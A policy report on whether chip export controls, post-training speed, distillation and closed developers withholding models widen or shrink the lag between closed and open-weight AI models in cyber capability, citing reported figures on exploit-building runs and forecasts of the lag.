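Restricting access to chips is the US government's main way to influence Chinese developers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Chip controls apply earlier, before a developer has trained the model.

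A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

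That forecast is about a total loss, and it is too early to see any effect. But slower releases could lengthen the lag a good deal. Suppose one company published every leading open-weight model, each five months behind when its weights came out. The lag would vary between five and 11 months if the company released a model every six months, and between five and 17 if it released one every 12 months. In reality, several companies take turns in the lead, so the rule would have to slow most of them to have this effect.

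Post-training can give defenders less time, and this is supported by evidence as well as prediction. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months without changing the base model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company needed more practice tasks than its staff could build, so AI agents built many of the environments and some of the reward signals. This removes much of the human work, although running the practice tasks still takes computing power. Other groups may also make an open-weight model more dangerous by training it further after its release, without any announcement from its developer.

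Distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, could also shorten the lag. Closed developers can limit it by blocking accounts that collect answers, but it is unknown how much the lag would grow if they succeeded. Z.ai credits its cyber gains to reinforcement learning instead.

Closed developers can also lengthen the real lead by withholding their strongest models. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports on a model that OpenAI had not yet released in early November. In one run, the model built 948 attacks that gave full control of a Linux system, and OpenAI's software wrote a patch for each flaw. The run cost 1.2 million dollars, or about 1,270 dollars per attack and patch.

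If OpenAI shares such patches before anyone else has a comparable model, defenders gain time beyond the lag between public releases. Someone must still review the patches, because work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode, cited in The Hacker News, shows that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. If a developer withholds a model without using it to help defenders, the gap between laboratories grows, but hospitals and software maintainers do not benefit.

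Predictions about the lag have a mixed record. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The first open-weight model near that level took less than three, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledged in September that such models had "now arrived". In the spring, Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by Interconnects, predicted that open-weight models would soon fall further behind in overall capability, and called a delay of six to 18 months a good balance between safety and openness. In cyber, AISI saw no clear change in the lag between July and December. Its range of four to seven months is mostly below Lambert's six to 18, although he counted from when a capability exists inside a closed laboratory, which can be months before its release.
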